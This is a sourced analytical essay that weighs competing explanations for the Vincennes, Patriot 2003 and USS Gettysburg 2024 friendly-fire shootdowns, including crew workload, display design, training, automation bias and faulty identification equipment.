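Rogers rejected the finding. Roberts recounts that Rogers asked a medical team how five people could have seen something that the data did not support. The team called it "highly implausible" that so many experienced people would distort their displays in the same way. The source for this reply is Rogers's own memoir, and he had an obvious interest in it. The argument also holds only if the five people made their mistakes separately. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of misreading the altitude, all five would misread it once in 100,000 times. If one person misread it and announced a descent to the others, that single mistake could account for all five reports. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the watchstanders who supported the coordinator might not have reached their conclusion independently.

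A simpler slip is also possible. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out the range, which really was falling, and that others took it for altitude, or that he swapped the two numbers himself. Scenario fulfilment is not needed to explain either mistake, but it would help to explain why no one questioned it.

### Displays and the way the Navy bought them

An operator who saw "11,000 feet" on a console had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding traces this weakness to the system's development in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the display to show how fast altitude was changing, but he lost a fierce argument with his boss about it.

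Ding's broader theory is that military software causes accidents because of how armed forces acquire it. Under the "waterfall" model, a contractor writes down the requirements, designs the system, builds it and then tests it, in that order. The people who will use it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Ding describes three ways in which this leads to accidents:

- Designers produce confusing controls and displays.
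- They fail to discover dangers that users would have noticed.
- They leave known dangers in place because it is too late to fix them.

Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis requirements document and then came for one meeting of a few hours. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that test crews could guess the direction, timing and type of simulated attacks. The auditors published this finding three weeks after the shootdown but had done their interviews before it, so hindsight did not shape the answers.

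The theory explains well why the danger existed, but less well why the crew made the mistake that day. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, pointed out that the adviser could have seen the altitude rising with a quick look at his console. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". A better altitude reading on his console would not have helped if he never looked at it. Crowe made a more promising suggestion, that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending so that the captain would see it without asking.

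Design and overload are also overlapping explanations, because a display that makes people subtract in their heads adds to their mental workload, most of all when they are busiest.

### Track numbers, organisation and missing checks

In the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) explains the false descent differently. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner track 4474. The Sides labelled it 4131, and Aegis matched the two tracks to the same aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later, 4474 was assigned through a British ship's data to an American aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could have called up this other aircraft, which Dotterway believes was descending.

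The recordings in the Department of Defense report partly support Dotterway. They show that one operator selected the new track 4474 for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, very close to the speed crew members later remembered for the airliner. But that track number had disappeared from the system by about 06:53:40, and Fogarty dated the first false altitude report that reached Rogers to shortly after 06:53:45. He also found that no mix-up had occurred in the data link between the ships. Dotterway's account remains possible, though unproven, because the timing rests partly on memory and the recordings do not include what Rogers and his adviser selected on their consoles.

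Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought, and that the more important cause was a lack of negative feedback, meaning information that prompts people to correct an error before it grows. Roberts reports that Dotterway found only one such correction in the incident. There could have been another if someone had followed up the officer's suggestion that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Roberts supervised Dotterway's thesis, and Dotterway relied on interviews with Rogers, so their three accounts are not independent.

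Rogers's reorganisation had removed one possible check. Crist wrote that an inexperienced air-warfare coordinator weakened the team and in effect "denied a double check" on its reports. This explanation does not rule out overload either. Even in Dotterway's account, the crew would normally have noticed the confusion over numbers, but had only about three minutes to do so.

### The captain's earlier choices

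Part of the mental load came from decisions Rogers made before the airliner took off. He took the ship towards the gunboats at high speed, asked permission to fire and continued the fight into Iranian territorial waters. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly, because the boats had fired on his helicopter and were approaching. The journalists John Barry and Roger Charles, whose 1992 *Newsweek* article Roberts summarises, described an "overeager captain" and accused the Navy of a cover-up.

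The Navy's first accounts gave critics good reason for suspicion. They wrongly placed the ship in international waters, on its way to defend a merchant vessel, and the airliner outside its airway. The captain's aggressive choices left his crew little attention to correct their misreading of the airliner's altitude, though his aggression does not explain the misreading itself.

There is moderate evidence that mental load contributed to the decision. Load explains fairly well why Rogers and his adviser did not check what they heard. The evidence that load caused the false reports is weaker, since a badly designed indicator, a swapped number or a confused track could each have done so. Senior officers disagreed on whether the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the question, because an unidentified aircraft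 was still approaching Rogers and not answering.

### What followed

The inquiry found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. Rogers stayed in command until 1989 and received the Legion of Merit for his service on the ship. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

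Crist also recommended that the Navy study stress and that it build measures of human performance into battle simulations, to assess the effect of "peak overloads". Five psychologists told Congress in October 1988 that predictable failures of judgement under stress had contributed to the shootdown, and called for more research. Congress funded the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Roberts objects that the psychologists had relied on Fogarty's report and turned his "may have" into an established fact.

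### The TADMUS experiments

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), by three of the programme's researchers, explains why such decisions overload memory. An officer may need about a dozen pieces of information to judge one aircraft, including its altitude, speed, course and response to warnings. Four suspicious aircraft would require nearly 50 pieces, many of which keep changing.

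Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) first tested experienced officers in simulators with the Navy's existing displays. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, they report that the officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. The officers also kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information. These mistakes are close to those that Dotterway and Fogarty attributed to the Vincennes crew, so the tests make both explanations more plausible, but they cannot show which one was true in 1988.

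Morrison and colleagues then built a prototype display to reduce how much officers had to remember. An arrow showed whether each aircraft was climbing, descending or level, and a graph showed its past altitude and range. Another panel listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, so that officers would notice facts that contradicted their first impression.

Eight expert teams tried the prototype, with most attention on the officers playing the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team went through four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft and ships and little time. They had only their usual displays in two of the scenarios and the prototype as well in the other two, and the researchers varied the order. With the prototype, the teams:

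- spent significantly less time talking to clarify the situation, as counted by the number of such messages
- identified significantly more of the critical contacts early
- took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats

The results suggest that better displays help experienced crews understand what is happening. They do not show that the altitude arrow would have saved Flight 655, because the researchers could not separate its effect from those of the other display features. Crews that take more defensive action also do not necessarily make fewer mistaken attacks. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to study the displays together with training in the last phase of the research.

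The training experiments used simulated Aegis command teams of five people and examined how they adapted their coordination as the situation changed. In one experiment, training significantly improved the teams' performance, but the level of stress had no clear effect. This does not show that stress was harmless on the Vincennes, because people in a simulator know that no missile is coming, and the experimenters may not have frightened or overloaded them enough.

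## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. The Patriot batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were set to attack without waiting for approval, so that case is closer to the use of an autonomous weapon than the Vincennes case, in which the captain had to authorise the attack.

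Much of the public evidence about the crews comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the human errors behind the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls writing a 1992 paper that urged the Army to be cautious with the automatic mode. He knows the system unusually well, but he also has a personal interest in an explanation that supports his warning.

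### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer tracks and classifies whatever is in the air, but the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators in either mode can abort a missile in flight.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. The Patriot's semi-automatic mode matches level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic mode matches level six, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator freezes, the system therefore attacks in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

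An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to begin, its computer would run most of the battle. This suited a system built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with a missed warhead.

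Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and many tracks are ambiguous. According to Hawley, it has the automatic mode because the logic was available and might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using that mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident in the automatic mode, and then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

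### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period.

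With so few real missiles, even a low error rate would have made most alarms false. If Patriot had misclassified one flight in every 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82% of its alarms would have been false. Keeping false alarms below true ones would have required misclassifying fewer than one flight in about 4,500. The actual problem was harder because up to 62 Patriot batteries could each observe the same aircraft many times.

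The rate of friendly fire looks very different per engagement than per flight. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Those two losses amount to about one in 20,000 flights. A pilot would care about the rate per flight, but the rate per engagement is more useful to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm.

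### The Tornado

The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. The main source on the shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The plane's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The criteria were very broad because they covered these missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq might have. A symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

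The battery's IFF equipment queried the track using Mode 4, an encrypted signal, and received no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry considered the missing codes a contributory factor, though a power failure might have disabled both modes.

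The crew could not easily ask anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) states that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's identification. The deployment decision was therefore a decision to authorise an attack.

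The British inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley's 2007 review says they had less than ten seconds, possibly because the two count from different moments. The inquiry also found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting must have looked like the most dangerous choice to people who thought a missile was heading for them.

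This crew was clearly under severe time pressure, but there is little evidence that they also had too many tasks, as Captain Rogers did on the Vincennes. Their training is a strong alternative explanation for the shootdown. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. If a battery was in automatic mode with a missile track on the screen, however, making a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire.

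On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, who controlled the air battle from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember, under pressure, what the order would do. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor had its own radar seeker and, finding no missile in the area, homed in on an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

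US Central Command, which ran the war, described the error differently. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises its findings:

- One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command post.
- The command post also designated its path as a missile track.
- Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected a missile and concluded that it was the target.
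- Each report made the others more confident, and the command post ordered a launch.

In Central Command's version, the command post intended to fire but misidentified the target. In Hawley's, the director misidentified the target and also changed the weapon's state without realising that this would let it attack. The deployment decision was therefore the launch order in Central Command's version and the readiness order in Hawley's. The difference matters because a clearer display of the firing mode could prevent the error Hawley describes but not the one Central Command describes. Electronic records might have settled the question, but Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Dallas television station CBS 11, reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

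The agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* reports that false tracks could appear when Patriot radars near each other followed the same aircraft and their pulses interfered. Two batteries affected by the same interference are not independent sources, just as five people on the Vincennes were not if they were all repeating one person's misreading.

Riggs, who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, based the rest of his reconstruction on unnamed Army sources. They told him the screen showed a predicted impact on the battery itself. Pressing one button would have displayed the track's speed, which would have distinguished a jet from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

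About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the symbol for White's companion aircraft change to that of a missile, and also received an order to launch. Its officers had more time because they were further from the front, and they held fire while they examined the flight data. This is the closest the case comes to a test of time pressure, and it suggests that a crew with the same equipment could catch the error if it had longer to look. But the crews may have differed in other ways, and the comparison relies on anonymous accounts.

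The next day, the screen of the battery that had fired showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but they did not trust the display and took no action. The larger number of apparent threats did not make them readier to fire, probably because they had just learned how wrong the display could be.

### From boredom to panic

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." His question led to Hawley's study, for which Hawley and his team spent the summer and autumn reading investigation documents, interviewing knowledgeable staff and watching crews train. They could reconstruct the conditions crews worked under, but not the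 workload of the two crews on the nights of the shootdowns.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something rare. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on it in the 1940s, after radar operators on long patrols had begun missing signals. Volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

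Hawley argues that automation makes this kind of monitoring more common but no easier. Operators have less to do from moment to moment, but they have more indicators to check because an automated system has more components. Staying alert is tiring even when a shift is quiet.

However, fading vigilance does not explain the 2003 errors very well. Mackworth's volunteers missed a faint signal, whereas the Patriot crews saw the symbol and believed it. The weeks before the F/A-18 shootdown had also been eventful. Riggs saw repeated false missile tracks in the battalion's command post in Kuwait, and once a contractor's employee threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The contractor's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

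A better explanation is that supervisors are slow to resume control, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone who has been directing an engagement already knows where the aircraft are and what they have been doing. A supervisor who has been leaving this to the computer must work it out before judging whether the computer is wrong. Hawley interprets the "minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to regain situation awareness. Supervisors also get less practice, so over the years they may lose the skill they need in an emergency.

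The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania gives an idea of how long re-entry can take. In Scharre's account, the control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed when it should have been open, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that had stuck open. Faulty or hidden indicators caused much of that delay, so a Patriot crew might diagnose a false track far sooner. But if a Patriot operator needed 20 seconds to take in a new track, 20 to check its speed and height, and 20 to ask another unit, those steps would take the whole minute in the British estimate. On Hawley's estimate, the operator would have to decide before finishing the first step.

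Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call the underlying problem a "Catch-22" in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. Designers automate a task because they think the computer does it better than a person, then ask a person to notice when the computer is wrong. Hawley and colleagues say a human controls the weapon only if the decision to fire comes from conscious judgement. By this standard, the Tornado crew's approval may not have counted as control, even though the weapon could not have fired without it. Hawley later wrote that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automated in practice.

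### Identification, communications or training

The inquiries found many of the same faults but gave them different weight.

| | Ministry of Defence (Tornado only) | Defense Science Board | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Faulty IFF on the aircraft, missing Mode 1 codes, missile criteria too broad | Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in exercises | Known classification errors, which crews did not learn about |
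| Communications | Battery lacked the wider air picture | Patriot, ships and radar aircraft shared too little information | Crews lacked the situation awareness to intervene |
| Training | Quick reactions and trust in the system | Trust in the software | Short courses, rote drills and inexperienced crews |
| Role of automation | Crew had too little reason to doubt the classification | Largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks | People had to supervise a system faster than they could understand it |

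Failed identification best explains the Tornado shootdown. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the aircraft would have prevented both the misclassification and the attack. Failed identification explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well if Hawley is right that the track was false, because no aircraft would have been at the track's location to reply.

Poor communications also explain the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The Patriot crew might have recognised the Tornado as friendly with a wider air picture. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command post were in contact, and each reinforced the others' mistake. A network helps operators only when it gives them information from a source without the same fault.

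Hawley's emphasis on training and trust applies to both cases, which is the main point in its favour. The Army's own board of inquiry supported him, criticising "rote drills" and calling Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. In his 2007 review, Hawley identifies automation bias among the operators but traces it to earlier decisions. Developers had automated tasks without establishing what was left for people to do, and nobody had fully fixed the classification errors found in testing.

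Jeffrey Ding, who blames the way armed forces buy software, doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had little time or information with which to overrule the computer. The battery that held its fire is evidence against him, but only for cases where operators have time to check. He is probably right about crews that have ten seconds to decide.

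Scharre regards the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, fast-moving systems will eventually produce however careful people are. He adds that an automated weapon can repeat one fault across a whole force, whereas people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes. In April 2003 several batteries picked up the same kind of false track, and one crew saved a second friendly aircraft by hesitating.

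### Punishment, restrictions and reforms

Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules. It found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In a statement to Parliament on the inquiry, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin said that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004).

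The tactical director in the F/A-18 case came closer to punishment. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight, though the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

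The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles during the invasion. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

The Army also revised the software, added oversight to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It tested a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis ship, because it no longer thought two people in a van should run an engagement alone. A larger crew can check more information, but the crew of the Vincennes, which had such a centre, still passed on a false altitude.

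In the 2006 test of the new software, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The Army's evaluators concluded that the software demanded more of operators than the training standard required. By 2017 Hawley thought the most important improvement was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. He listed several problems that remained:

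- Training was not substantially longer and was still too short for so complex a job.
- Operators moved to other posts before they became truly proficient.
- The Army had not adopted the new approaches to training that researchers had recommended.
- Crews in software tests still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

*Machine Failing* reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that the reforms had not changed how the Army and its contractors develop such systems. It relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, so it adds little independent evidence about the crews. A non-fatal friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 has renewed concern about automated weapons. The incident is the subject of New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

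### The case for more automation

Hawley would keep the automatic mode, mainly because of saturation attacks, in which an enemy fires more missiles at once than people can deal with. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the operator can approve only six. In that case, requiring human approval causes the overload. An operator who distrusts the computer and keeps interrupting it can do similar harm.

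A single ballistic missile can also arrive too fast for a human to approve the intercept. Under the Air Force's 2003 restriction, getting permission could take longer than the time available to intercept a missile. Hawley calls it lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

Neither argument justifies using the automatic mode all the time. Iraq fired nine missiles over 30 days, which was not a saturation attack, and many friendly aircraft were in the air. Hawley argues that crews should learn from experience when they can trust the computer and when they need to check it. They would need far more expertise than the Army gave them, and a system that lets them use it. He describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few chances for an operator to influence an engagement once it has begun.

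The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also expected future wars in which Patriot would face aircraft and missiles at the same time. The crew would need to slow down for one track and let the computer act immediately on another, while relying on the same computer to distinguish between the two.

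## The Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and the friendly-fire losses of 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The ship's crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen.

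The Gettysburg carried the Aegis combat system, as the Vincennes had in 1988, and in both cases the captain decided to fire. The Vincennes crew misreported correct radar data, whereas on the Gettysburg some of the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was faulty and the watch team did not know. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 but redacted it heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), so the public evidence about who knew what has gaps.

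### From the first strike to the second missile

The Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and had reached the Red Sea only three days earlier. According to Air Force Times' timeline from the 152-page report, the carrier's strike group launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen at about 17:00 GMT on 21 December. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that this "surprised" him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

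The ships and aircraft then spent several hours fending off cruise missiles and attack drones, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. A US official told the defence news site TWZ that the group shot down two of each (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*), and there were reports of more drones in the air.

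Commanders eventually ordered the defending jets back to the carrier. Observers on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed. At 23:25 GMT the ship fired at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets. The jet's crew saw the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them.

About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18F saw another missile turn their way. The pilot switched on the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the pilot's estimate that the missile passed "one to two plane lengths" behind the jet.

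Accounts differ on what stopped the second missile. The Associated Press reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, whereas the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it fell into the sea. A deliberate abort would mean that someone on the Gettysburg had recognised the mistake within seconds.

### Hours of defence and a tired crew

Every real missile that evening made the next unidentified contact look more like a missile. The attack also took up the captain's attention, because he had to follow it and his own ship's response while friendly jets were flying back towards him. Business Insider, which reviewed the report before its release, found signs of confusion over whether the attack had ended. This should have affected how the crew judged an approaching contact, which could easily be a missile during the attack but was more likely to be a returning jet afterwards.

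Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the people on watch to understand what was happening, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Business Insider adds that they thought crew fatigue may have played a role. These findings are cautious, as in the Vincennes inquiry. "Physiological and psychological factors" could also cover tiredness, stress and expectation, which call for different remedies.

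The evidence of fatigue is firmer for other crews in the strike group. Task & Purpose reports that a separate inquiry found tired sailors had cut corners in maintaining the carrier's arresting gear, the cables that stop landing jets. One of those cables failed in May 2025, and another F/A-18 was lost. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists fatigue as a contributing factor in the Truman's collision with a merchant ship that February. But the carrier's crew had been operating for weeks or months by then, whereas the Gettysburg was on its third day in the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) mentions limited sleep between long shifts, but it describes the strike group as a whole.

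The watch in the Gettysburg's combat information center also changed while the jets were returning. A new watch is less tired, but it has to build its own picture of the situation and knows only what the previous watch remembers to pass on. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the ship's IFF equipment was malfunctioning. The handover may therefore have reduced the team's situation awareness as well as its fatigue, when the captain most needed an informed team.

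### Faults the watch did not know about

A warship can recognise a friendly jet in several ways, so the failure of one should not lead to a shootdown. TWZ, The Aviationist and Air Force Times describe problems with nearly all of these methods that night.

| Source of help | What it offers | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from the aircraft | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and replies not matched to the right track |
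| Link 16, a military data link | Positions and identities that friendly aircraft send out themselves | Down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, after weeks of degraded performance |
| The ship's main radar | A continuous track of each aircraft | Reduced coverage until shortly before the launches, because a helicopter was landing |
| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | A second view from above | Radar trouble |
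| The flight plan | When and from where the jets will return | Not well understood on the Gettysburg |

Link 16 had come back more than two hours before the ship fired, so the outage alone does not explain the mistake. But investigators listed a fault in the position reports that aircraft send over the link among the ship's deficiencies. Defense-Aerospace, citing another account of the report, says the ship's identification systems failed an average of 11 times a day. The figure is second-hand, but it fits the watchstanders' descriptions of frequent trouble.

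The faults did the most harm because they were hidden. A contact appears as "unknown" whether it is hostile or a friend whose reply the equipment missed. Suppose nine in ten contacts approaching the ship are friendly jets and one in ten is a missile. If the equipment fails to recognise one friend in 100, about 92% of unknown contacts will be missiles. If it fails to recognise 30 in 100, only about 27% will be. An operator who has not heard about the fault will still assume that an unknown contact is almost certainly a missile.

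The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made this worse. Someone sure of that has no reason to wonder whether an unknown contact is a friendly aircraft whose IFF reply is missing, and might dismiss even a clear warning about the IFF. Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working and to distractions on watch.

The Associated Press reports that the investigators faulted the crew on watch for relying too much on technology. The crew showed some automation bias, since the report also mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. But people who do not know that a device is broken are also misinformed, and telling them is much better than training them to be more sceptical.

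### Seven days out of forty-five

The Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist reports that, before the two crews deployed, a shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that they had worked down a list of tasks with no chance to find out what went wrong and try something else.

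The Gettysburg also did not take part in planning the attack on 21 December. According to Air Force Times, the carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence briefing that did not reach every unit involved, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. Members of the cruiser's watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

This added to the captain's work as well as depriving him of information. A crew that expects two jets from the south at about 23:25 can check a new contact against the schedule, but without a schedule it has to identify each contact from scratch, using displays that were unreliable that night. People who have rarely worked together also have to put more effort into communicating, because they are less sure whom to ask and what the others already know.

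### The missed calls to cease fire

The strike group's staff got their first warning at 23:25, when their legal officer noticed friendly "blue tracks" on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", would have saved the staff from explaining the problem over a busy circuit. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

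Both missiles left the ship within about the first minute. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, but one given at the end of the five minutes could have protected only the third aircraft. Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second launch. Task & Purpose quotes Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, as saying that senior officers must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. But to stop the second launch, the admiral would have had to learn of the mistake, understand it and get an order through in about a minute.

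TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the pilots conflicting information. Not hearing a call would fit the narrowing of attention that psychologists find under high mental load, but someone who heard a call and ignored it may have trusted the display more. The published findings do not distinguish between these two failures, so the unheeded calls are weak evidence of overload.

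### The judgement on the captain

Investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the combat information center could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

One finding in the report seems to count against overload as an explanation. The investigators wrote that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and intervening when someone is making a mistake. On this view, a more assertive crew could have prevented the shootdown under the same task load.

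However, the information was spread across several people and ships. One person knew the IFF was unreliable, another could see a blue track, and others knew that jets were still in the air. Someone had to put these facts together, which is difficult when everyone is busy with their own task. The investigators also had months to assemble the "totality of information". Hodges could have asked for it, but he would have needed to know what to ask.

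U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's summary, attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, forceful backup and cohesion. It mentions neither fatigue nor workload. Public accounts do not give the number of contacts Hodges was judging or the time he had to judge each one.

The case for overload is therefore weaker here than in the Vincennes shootdown, where recorded button presses showed an operator struggling with his console. The hidden faults and the belief that everyone had landed are enough to explain why the watch misidentified the jets. Workload may help explain why nobody corrected the mistake in time, but so may poor training and reluctance to challenge a captain.

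Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ say that he was "relieved", a word the Navy uses for ordinary handovers as well as dismissals. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy fired him for cause. Officials said they had taken action "across all the operators involved" but declined to give details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group, given its faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

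### Repairs and retraining

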